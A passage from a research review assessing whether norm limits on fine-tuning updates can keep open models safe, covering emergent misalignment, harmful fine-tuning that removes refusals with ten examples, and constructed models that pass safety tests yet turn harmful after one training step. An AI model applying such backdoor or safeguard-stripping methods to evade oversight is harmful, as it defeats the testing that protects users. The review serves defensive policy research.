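Even much tighter limits leave some room to store information. When Chen, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, the weight change had a norm of 0.071. Changing only 338,000 of the weights by one step each gives the same norm. The choice of which weights to change, and whether to move each one up or down, can record about 5.7 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes.

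A weight change can store information without the model learning it, because learning requires the network to be able to use what the weights contain. For example, someone could hide a compressed file in the rounding steps and recover it by comparing the new weights with the old ones. The file would affect the model like random noise of 0.00012 per weight, far less than the 0.003 that caused little loss of performance in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's answers would hardly change, and it could not answer questions about the file.

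Training must also find useful weights by following gradients, which is much harder than writing bits directly. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that trained networks can store about two bits per weight, but that estimate comes from long training on synthetic facts with no limit on how far the weights could move. It doesn't show how much a model could learn within a small norm limit. The storage example rules out one possible guarantee, but it doesn't establish how much capability a norm-limited model can gain in practice.

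### How small an adapter can be

Most fine-tuning is either supervised or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Thinking Machines argue that common forms of reinforcement learning give a model far less information than training on example answers. An example answer of a thousand tokens may contain around a thousand bits, while a verdict of right or wrong contains at most one. In one of their runs, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, so it received at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for that model, with rank 1, has 3 million trainable numbers. The same reasoning gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model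 trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Even 5.3 million bits would fit, in principle, within the norm of 0.071 above.

Their experiments support the argument. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at several ranks, and searched for the best learning rate for each. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose a Llama model because recent Qwen models were pre-trained on data meant to improve their maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has added.

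Supervised training can exceed the capacity of a small adapter. On Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters did too at first, but slowed at a point that depended on their rank. At two bits per trainable number, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits. Text contains roughly one bit per token, so memorising 6 million tokens would fill it. Learning only the general patterns in the text should take less capacity.

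Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two directions that each weight matrix stretches most and mixes them according to fixed random patterns. Training adjusts only how much of each pattern to add. Many matrices can share the same adjustable numbers, so a handful of numbers can alter the whole model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with these results:

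| Trained numbers | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The rise from 76 to 91 per cent may overstate what the model learned. For a second experiment, Morris and colleagues used a baseline from earlier work, in which the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Some of the first gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The second experiment is more convincing because it includes harder problems. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Training 196 numbers raised the average to 53.2, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2.

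Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Differences between models fit this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. If larger models also need to move a shorter distance from their original weights, premise 3 will become less plausible as models grow. All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

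Neither project measured the norm of its updates. A single trained number can multiply its fixed pattern by any amount, so an adapter with 13 numbers could still move the weights a long way. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) shows that developers can set the number of trained parameters and the distance the weights move separately. In its TinyLoRA runs, it adjusts the learning rate to the number of trained parameters so that adapters of different sizes move the weights equally far per step.

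### How many weights change

In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues found evidence for the idea that fine-tuning makes only small, localised changes. For *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they built small transformers with known abilities, such as counting how often one symbol appears in a string, and fine-tuned them to count a different symbol. The old ability usually survived underneath a thin "wrapper", and removing a few weights or neurons often restored it. These were mostly toy models, which Jain and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned at low learning rates. The finding also applies only where the base model already has a relevant ability, so it is evidence about eliciting existing abilities, not learning new ones.

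Later work on full-sized models found small but widespread changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, which they group under reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, the model scored 72.2 per cent on a maths test, compared with 69.8 per cent originally.

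Rounding explains part of this. In bfloat16, a weight stays unchanged if training tries to move it by less than about half the gap between adjacent representable values. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a check suited to this format and found a wider range, with 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes exceeded the rounding threshold, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Rounding can have the same effect in other kinds of training. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) reports that 77 to 98 per cent of weights never changed in early runs that stored them in bfloat16, while practically all of them changed with 32-bit storage.

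A low count of changed weights may therefore mean only that most changes were tiny, so we need to measure directly how far the model has moved.

### Measured distances

The most useful measurements come from Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*. They calculated relative norms for published models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and tested most of the models on five sets of maths problems. These are some of their results:

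| Starting model and training | Relative norm | Average maths score before | Average maths score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 35.8 | 50.1 |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 9.6 | 49.7 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 60.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised | 2.4% | 35.8 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised | 7.3% | 5.0 | 8.6 |
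| MiMo-7B, supervised | 18.9% | 9.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 29.0% | 21.2 | 60.4 |

The two MiMo runs started from the same base model. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 40 points with a weight change whose relative norm was 0.2 per cent. Supervised training raised it by 56 points but moved the weights almost 100 times as far. A model can therefore go from failing nearly every problem to solving half of them with very little change to its weights, so premise 3 is false as a general claim about capabilities.

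Other measurements also show that reinforcement learning moves weights very little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative norm of about 0.1 per cent for the weight change after full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight model, and about 0.015 per cent after LoRA training of a 32-billion-weight model. No weight in either model moved by more than 1 per cent of the typical spread of weights in its matrix.

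Supervised runs might change the weights more only because they use more data. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tested this by training two Qwen models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the same amount of data and number of steps. Reinforcement learning still changed the weights substantially less. The paper based its measure on the sum of absolute changes rather than the Frobenius norm, so the result supports the ranking of the two methods but not particular Frobenius distances.

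Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights move little because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly, which limits how far the weights move. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training on answers close to the model's own was a main reason so few weights changed, while explicit penalties on KL divergence made little difference.

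#### Two apparent exceptions

Two reinforcement learning runs in Qi and colleagues' data have much larger relative norms, of about 8 per cent, but at least one of these figures may have been measured from the wrong model. Qi and colleagues measured the distance of UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL from Qwen3-14B, which is already a finished assistant. Zhu and colleagues list UniReason's starting point as the raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and found that 68 per cent of the weights were unchanged from that model. If they are right, most of the 8 per cent could be the distance between the two Qwen models. A supervised version of UniReason was about as far from Qwen3-14B, at 8.4 per cent, which fits this explanation.

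The same mistake could explain why *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reported a conflicting result. The paper found that about 98 per cent of weights changed in every variant of Qwen3-14B it examined, and that reinforcement learning changed the weights about as much as supervised training did.

#### Distance does not predict the gain

In Qi and colleagues' data, one supervised run changed the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 2.4 per cent in relative norm and slightly lowered its maths score, while reinforcement learning moved the same model's weights one twenty-fourth as far and raised the score by 14 points. *PRISM* (2026) similarly compares reinforcement learning runs that started from a base model with runs that started from a version given an extra round of training, called mid-training. The weights moved almost equally far in both cases, but final performance differed.

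Altaf shows that an update's effect on capabilities depends heavily on its direction. A random update of the same size as a real one cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60 to 5 per cent. Qi and colleagues deleted parts of a finished update to Qwen3-8B. Deleting the part that only strengthened or weakened the base model's existing directions lowered the maths score by 4.3 points, while deleting a random part of the same norm lowered it by 15.2.

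Qi and colleagues conclude that pre-training builds a model's structure and that later training mainly reorganises how the model uses it, which would make most fine-tuning a form of elicitation. Part of their evidence is that later training hardly changes the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its main directions. This is weak evidence on its own, because Altaf's random update ruined the model while leaving a summary of the singular values almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues' tests of which parts of an update matter are better evidence, although those tests were also almost entirely in mathematics.

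### Whether a tight cap blocks large-scale learning

The case for a norm limit is stronger when fine-tuning must teach a lot of new material. Developers often do this through continued pre-training, where a model learns to predict large amounts of new text from a field such as mathematics or programming.

Altaf compared the directions of the weights before and after different kinds of training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For seven pairs of base models and general assistants, the similarity was at least 0.99. For three Qwen models specialising in maths or code, which had trained on far more data, it was only 0.20 to 0.60. If the total size of the weights stays the same, the relative norm is

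√(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

This gives a weight change of at most 14 per cent of the norm of the base model's weights for the assistants, and roughly 90 to 126 per cent for the specialists.

A cap of 1 per cent would have ruled out all three specialists, along with 10 of the 11 supervised stages that Qi and colleagues measured. It would have allowed 16 of their 18 stages of reinforcement learning or preference training, with each change measured from the model that stage started from.

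A norm limit could still prevent a fine-tuner from building up the knowledge that a later small update brings out, if the regulator measures distance from a general model. Several of the most efficient reinforcement learning runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been through large-scale training in mathematics. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that only 2.3 per cent of the maths model's weights are the same as in the general model, Qwen2.5-7B. Measured from Qwen2.5-7B, the maths model would probably be outside any tight limit before reinforcement learning began.

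This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from models trained without a cap, whose weights can move much further than they need to. In the earlier experiment with RoBERTa, a penalty cut the distance by almost two-thirds with hardly any loss of accuracy. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also reports excess movement. Training a 4-billion-weight model for 32 passes through a supervised maths dataset, instead of two, moved a small subset of its weights very far from the base, and the extra movement did not simply refine what the model had learned in the first two passes.

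The few experiments that did restrict distance were small, and their results were mixed. Tight constraints held back learning in Chen, Shen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, but a milder distance penalty did not stop Qwen3-4B from learning facts about 200 fictitious authors. To settle the question, someone would have to continue pre-training a model on a large body of unfamiliar material under a series of hard caps, search for the best training method at each cap, and test what the model had learned. A sufficiently tight cap would probably block large-scale new learning, but nobody yet knows how tight it would have to be.

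Whether a norm limit restricts dangerous capabilities therefore depends heavily on the base model's training data. If the developer removed almost everything about a dangerous subject from that data, a fine-tuner would have to teach the model the subject, and a norm limit might make that harder. If the data included the relevant textbooks and papers, a small update may be enough to bring out the capability.

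### Gains that need no change to the weights

Even a limit of zero would leave several ways to improve a model's performance. A user can connect it to tools such as a code interpreter, retrieve documents that were not in its training data and add them to the prompt, or write better prompts. A user can also give the model more computing power for each answer, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts.

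*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates in its summary that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power on each answer can typically replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²³ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁵. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much per answer corresponds to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These are rough figures from experiments designed for other purposes. The user also has to pay for the extra computing power on every answer, which may be affordable for someone who needs only a few very good answers.

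Fine-tuning can make these gains larger. During reinforcement learning, the models that Thinking Machines trained began to write longer chains of reasoning, backtrack and check their own work. An update well inside a norm limit could therefore make a model much better at using extra computing power. A defender of norm limits could reply that the base model offers all of these gains too, so they are among the risks accepted under premise 1, but the base model does not offer the increase that comes from fine-tuning.

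Distillation, which trains a different model on the first one's outputs, is another way around the limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests that reusing an existing model in this and similar ways can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. For example, DeepSeek used outputs from its 671-billion-weight model R1 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose average score on Qi and colleagues' maths tests rose from 31.3 to 49.2. The two models have different shapes, so the distance between their weights is undefined. The smaller model's weights moved 19 per cent from their starting point, so a norm limit on that model would have caught this case. However, no such limit applies to a new model trained from scratch on R1's answers.

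## Harmful changes that fit within a small norm

Premise 3 covers dispositions as well as capabilities. A disposition is what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as refusing dangerous requests or deceiving its users. Turning a helpful assistant into a hostile one takes little new knowledge, because the base model's training data already included many examples of villains and liars. If a small update can bring out a hidden ability, it may also be able to bring out a harmful disposition.

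The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The training examples never mentioned the security flaws. On eight questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

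The effect varies considerably between models and datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced the effect in all 12, though some test questions were about people's safety and so overlapped with the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can also change substantially with the choice of judge, usually another language model. Differences of one or two percentage points therefore deserve little weight.

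### Narrow and general misalignment

Training on bad medical advice could produce a model that gives bad advice only about medicine, or one that misbehaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training tends to produce general misbehaviour. They fine-tuned a Qwen chat model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60 per cent of the model's answers to medical questions contained bad advice, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

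Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned was surprisingly hard. Soligo and colleagues first mixed good advice from other fields into the training data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

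A KL penalty worked better. During training, it penalised any difference between the model's output probabilities and those of the original chat model on questions from other fields. The best model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the narrow solution exists and performs the narrow task well, but ordinary training does not find it.

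Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds: a rank-32 LoRA adapter, a rank-1 adapter, and a single vector added to the model's activations. Each acted on only one of the model's 48 layers.

To test the effect of norm, the researchers multiplied each finished adapter by a range of factors, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. They measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss at a smaller norm. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

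They also tested how well each solution withstood noise, by replacing an adapter x with

√(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x and ε is here the amount of noise, not a norm limit. If y is as long as x, the result has the same norm as the original. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. Both the vector and the LoRA adapters moved back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

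The general solution changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, as measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. This bears directly on premise 2 because the general solution needed the smaller norm but caused the larger change in behaviour.

#### Why the general solution has a lower loss

One hypothesis is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or non-medical, and some questions are ambiguous. A question about protein powder might count as medical or as fitness advice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training answer, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

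Suppose a general model gives every harmful training answer a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is 0.11. A narrow model gives 95 per cent of the answers a probability of 0.95, but it wrongly treats the questions for the other 5 per cent as non-medical and gives those answers a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about the same for both models, but the narrow model's average loss is 0.28. Training would therefore favour the general model, even though every training example is medical.

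Some of the result follows from the set-up, because the narrow models had to satisfy an extra condition, which cannot improve the lowest achievable loss, either overall or within a given norm. Training without this condition reaches a broadly misaligned solution, which is the informative part of the result. Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a given norm, the general solution affects the model's predictions of ordinary pre-training text more than the narrow one does. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on a concept already prominent in the model, which would make emergent misalignment a form of elicitation.

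Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### Whether a tight cap favours broad misalignment

If broad misalignment takes a smaller weight change than the narrow solution, a norm limit could make matters worse. For example, if the broad solution reaches a certain training loss at a norm of 1 and the narrow solution needs a norm of 1.5, any cap between the two would allow the broad solution and rule out the narrow one.

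This could affect people with legitimate aims. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes realistic but wrong medical advice for testing medical students. Its developer would want the narrow solution but might be unable to reach it within the limit. The spillover example had the same problem, because the update with fewer side effects was longer.

But the experiments do not establish that a cap would have this effect, because Soligo and colleagues rescaled their adapters after training instead of training them under a cap. Shrinking an adapter to half its norm doesn't usually give the best adapter of that norm. Training under a cap might produce a different adapter, perhaps a narrow one that also has a small norm. The KL penalty discouraged changes in other fields but did not favor small updates, so the narrow adapters may have had larger norms than necessary.

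A very tight cap might also keep broad misalignment from showing in a model's answers. When Soligo and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, some models gave misaligned answers only after the adapter was scaled up. The models had learned the general direction, but not strongly enough to affect their answers. A cap could hold a model in the same state. That would protect users, but testers would not see how close the model was to becoming misaligned.

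#### The closest test so far

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, came closest to testing the idea. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with an L2-SP penalty on distance from the original weights. Without the penalty, the model learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. They wanted to know whether a smaller update would keep the model from learning the narrow skill and push it towards general misalignment instead.

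It did not. As they strengthened the penalty, the measured rate of insecure code fell from 9.9 per cent to zero. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 0.12 per cent without the penalty, then 0.75, 0.62 and 1.12 per cent as the penalty grew. The last figure is nearly ten times the first, but the increase is probably noise, because they measured similar rates of 0.9 to 1.0 per cent after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

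This is mild evidence against the worry about caps, since the model lost the narrow skill without becoming broadly misaligned. It is only mild because Drake and Eberstadt ran each penalty strength once and used data that caused no broad misalignment even without the penalty. As they point out, the test shows that the penalty did not create broad misalignment, but it cannot show whether the penalty would reduce or preserve misalignment that training would otherwise cause. Training on bad medical advice would have been more informative, because full fine-tuning on it made about 22 per cent of the same model's answers misaligned. The strongest penalty also prevented the model from learning the task, so that run could not show which solution training would favour.

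#### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train models on bad medical advice under a series of hard caps on the norm of the weight change. At each cap, the experimenters would search for the best training settings, then train some models with a KL penalty on other fields and some without. They would also need to train control models on good advice and repeat each kind of run several times.

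Models should be compared with others that give bad medical advice equally often. If their rate of general misalignment rises as the cap tightens, the cap favours the broad solution. If bad medical advice and general misalignment decline together, the cap just weakens training. The worst result for a regulator would be a range of caps within which models could learn the task without the KL penalty but not with it, because those caps would rule out the narrow models but allow the broad ones.

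### Other restrictions on training

Several studies have measured how varying other aspects of fine-tuning affects emergent misalignment. None directly tests a norm limit, but they help show when restricting training is likely to work.

#### LoRA rank

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA contributes to the misalignment. An adapter with few degrees of freedom may be unable to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing malicious persona that would write such code anyway. If so, adapters with very low rank should learn too little to cause harm, those with very high rank should learn the narrow skill, and misalignment should peak in between.

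Researchers at FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50, as predicted, but at a rate of only about 2 per cent. Most of the effect came from two test questions, and some others showed different patterns. A statistically significant amount of misalignment remained at high ranks. The researchers describe the results as noisy.

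Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, where broad misalignment was highest at the lowest rank:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The two results may be compatible. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered the learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no misalignment, so where the peak falls probably depends on how far training goes as well as on rank. The pattern also depends on the model, since they saw no peak in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

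Rank and norm are different properties of an update, and neither study held the norm fixed while changing the rank. The studies do suggest that restricting an update can make its side effects worse if the restriction rules out a specific solution but leaves a broad one available. Whether a norm limit does this remains an open question. Drake and Eberstadt conclude from their penalty test that the structure of the update matters for insecure code, not its size.

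Drake and Eberstadt's explanation also accounts for the difference between datasets. Writing insecure code is unlike general malice, so a model with enough freedom can learn one without the other. Giving harmful medical advice is much closer to general malice, so learning it moves the model most of the way toward general malice. This fits the finding that training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, at rates of 21 to 29 per cent. But Drake and Eberstadt call their direct measure of this closeness weak and offer the explanation as a proposal.

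#### Learning schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different path through training could lead to a better result. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a dataset of risky financial advice, trying 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during a run. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly.

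Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. A large gap in alignment would suggest that the better run had found a narrower solution. On the original set of 24 test questions, the largest gap was about 17 points out of 100, but it shrank as they added questions. On a set of 320 questions about harmful topics, it was about 2 points. In general, models that had learned the financial advice better were more misaligned.

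So changing the schedule did not let the model learn the narrow task without also becoming broadly misaligned. A norm limit would presumably not prevent this either if it only changed the route to the same solution, while a limit that stopped the model from fully learning the task would reduce both task performance and misalignment. But the test covered only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately vary how far the weights moved.

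#### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are more encouraging for norm limits. They saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than a model trained for the same length of time on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, this copy had learned 93 per cent of the narrow task on average. In five of the seven, stopping training at that point would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of task performance.

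Weights usually move further from the base model as training continues, so a well-chosen norm limit might act like early stopping. A lower learning rate also helped. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o without giving them access to saved copies. For that model, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance.

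With medical advice, by contrast, broad misalignment appeared when the models had learned 39 per cent of the task on average, and stopping early never prevented it while preserving 90 per cent of the task performance. A regulator who set ε by studying insecure code could therefore choose a limit that fails for medical advice.

Despite an apparent conflict, these results may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who could not find a run that learned the task better and stayed better aligned. A model's task score can reach its ceiling while its training loss continues to fall, and the misalignment may appear during that later stage. Financial advice may also resemble medical advice more than it resembles code.

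Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice, although Drake and Eberstadt note that studies of other model families differ on the effect of size. In the earlier tests on Qwen, larger models tolerated more random noise in their weights, so a large model could look robust in a noise test and still be easy to misalign by fine-tuning.

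### Safety training lost after a few examples

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats as a related but distinct failure. The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises its results for policymakers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples caused both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat to answer most harmful requests, including kinds not in the examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened safety, but less.

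Those models are now old, but *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) describes the loss of safety as persisting, even when the fine-tuning data is benign. Researchers have developed defences for every stage, from the original safety training to repairs after fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) reviewed many of these defences and cited evidence that freezing the neurons most important to safety does not generally prevent fine-tuning attacks. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found better training settings, but these help only against accidental loss of safety.

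Using few examples doesn't guarantee a small norm, because a training program can repeat the same ten examples many times. But it does limit how much new information the model can receive. Ten examples cannot teach a model how to carry out a wide range of harmful requests, so that knowledge must already have been in the model. Stanford HAI also concludes that the training removes guardrails and reveals behaviour that was already there.

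Harmful fine-tuning can also move the weights only a short distance. In the measurements by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the run on harmful requests moved the weights less than a tenth as far as one ordinary step of full fine-tuning can, but in a direction that quickly destroys safety. Premise 3 therefore looks even weaker for dispositions than for capabilities.

This is consistent with the theorem of Chen, Shen and colleagues, but suggests that the theorem's constant L is large. Springer and colleagues go further and argue that, under their assumptions, fine-tuning must reduce safety somewhat, even within the region around the aligned model that developers would normally trust.

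### Misalignment after one gradient step

The argument for norm limits also depends on our being able to tell whether the base model is safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model's answers is not enough to tell whether it will stay safe after further training.

In this theorem, a model is aligned if it never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones. Under mild conditions, for any aligned model and any fine-tuning data, however harmless, there is another model that gives the same answers to every possible input but produces a forbidden answer after a single gradient step on that data. Before that step, no test based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two models, even with unlimited questions.

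This is possible because different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. Take the two-weight network from earlier, f(x) = a × b × x, with x = 1. A gradient step with learning rate η and error signal g changes the output by about

η × g × (a² + b²)

If a = b = 1, this is 2 × η × g. If a = 100 and b = 0.01, the network computes the same function, but a step with the same η and g changes its output by 10,000 × η × g, which is 5,000 times as much. The step is about 71 times as long in the second network, so the output also changes about 71 times as much per unit of distance. The proof uses a more general version of this rescaling, with a matrix in place of a single factor.

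Bakman and colleagues also built language models with this property. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, then failed badly after one training step on harmless data. Larger models could contain more hidden bad behaviour. Bakman and colleagues trained these models specifically to behave this way, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces such models.

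A single step can be long, so a norm limit might block some of these changes. It would not block them all, because rescaling can also reduce the distance a change requires, as the earlier example with this network showed.

For a norm limit to work, premise 1 would have to hold for every model within ε of the base model. A regulator cannot establish this by querying the base model, and would have to examine its weights or trust the developer who supplied them. Testing the fine-tuned model would help but would not be conclusive, because fine-tuning can plant a backdoor that the tests miss.

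## Limiting direction or behaviour instead of size

A norm limit bounds the size of an update but not its direction, so one response is to restrict the directions in which the weights can move. Another is to restrict how much the model's outputs can change, rather than the weights.

The size of a weight change can be a poor guide to its effect. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produced larger weight updates than full fine-tuning but smaller shifts in the models' internal activations on harmless inputs. The LoRA updates were nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, while the full fine-tuning updates overlapped with them much more.

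### Staying near the alignment direction

Many developers release a model both as a raw text predictor and as a safety-trained assistant. Subtracting the raw weights from the assistant's weights gives the alignment direction:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The hope is that V captures the changes that made the model safe, so that moving further along V preserves safety and moving in other directions endangers it. Here the base model is the assistant, because fine-tuning starts from it, and the raw version is its unaligned counterpart.

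Suppose safety training changed only one entry of a small matrix, so the change V has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0). Someone then fine-tunes the assistant with an update whose rows are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4). The update's norm is √0.27, or about 0.52.

#### Projecting the finished update

*Safe LoRA* (2024) corrects an update after training. It multiplies the update by

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which keeps only the output directions that V can produce. (If VᵀV has no inverse, as in this example, a pseudo-inverse does the same job.) In the example, this keeps the top row, (0.3, 0.1), and deletes the bottom one, which reduces the norm to 0.32. The method does this only in layers where the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold. Here the similarity is 0.32/0.52 = 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave the update alone and a threshold of 0.7 would project it.

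With the exact formula, C is the identity matrix when V is square and has full rank, so the projection changes nothing. In practice, the method uses a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is not a true projection because it also rescales what it keeps. In the example, it halves the top row to (0.15, 0.05). Some of the method's success may therefore come from shrinking updates instead of redirecting them.

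The results are consistent with that explanation. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests. Correcting every LoRA layer reduced this to 3 per cent, its rate before fine-tuning, and returned the model's general helpfulness score almost exactly to its original value, as erasing the update would also have done.

A more demanding test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues. Fine-tuning raised the summary score from 34 to 51 per cent and harmful compliance from 3 to 45 per cent. Correcting 7 layers cut compliance to 9 per cent and left the summary score at 50 per cent. The harmful part of an update can therefore be partly separated from the useful part, at least by layer.

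#### Penalising other directions during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the constraint during training instead. They add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × ‖(I − C)Δ‖²

In the example, the penalty applies to the bottom row of the update but not the top row. When λ is 1, it equals 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17.

They justify this with the idea of a "narrow safety basin". Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data before the model became unsafe. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

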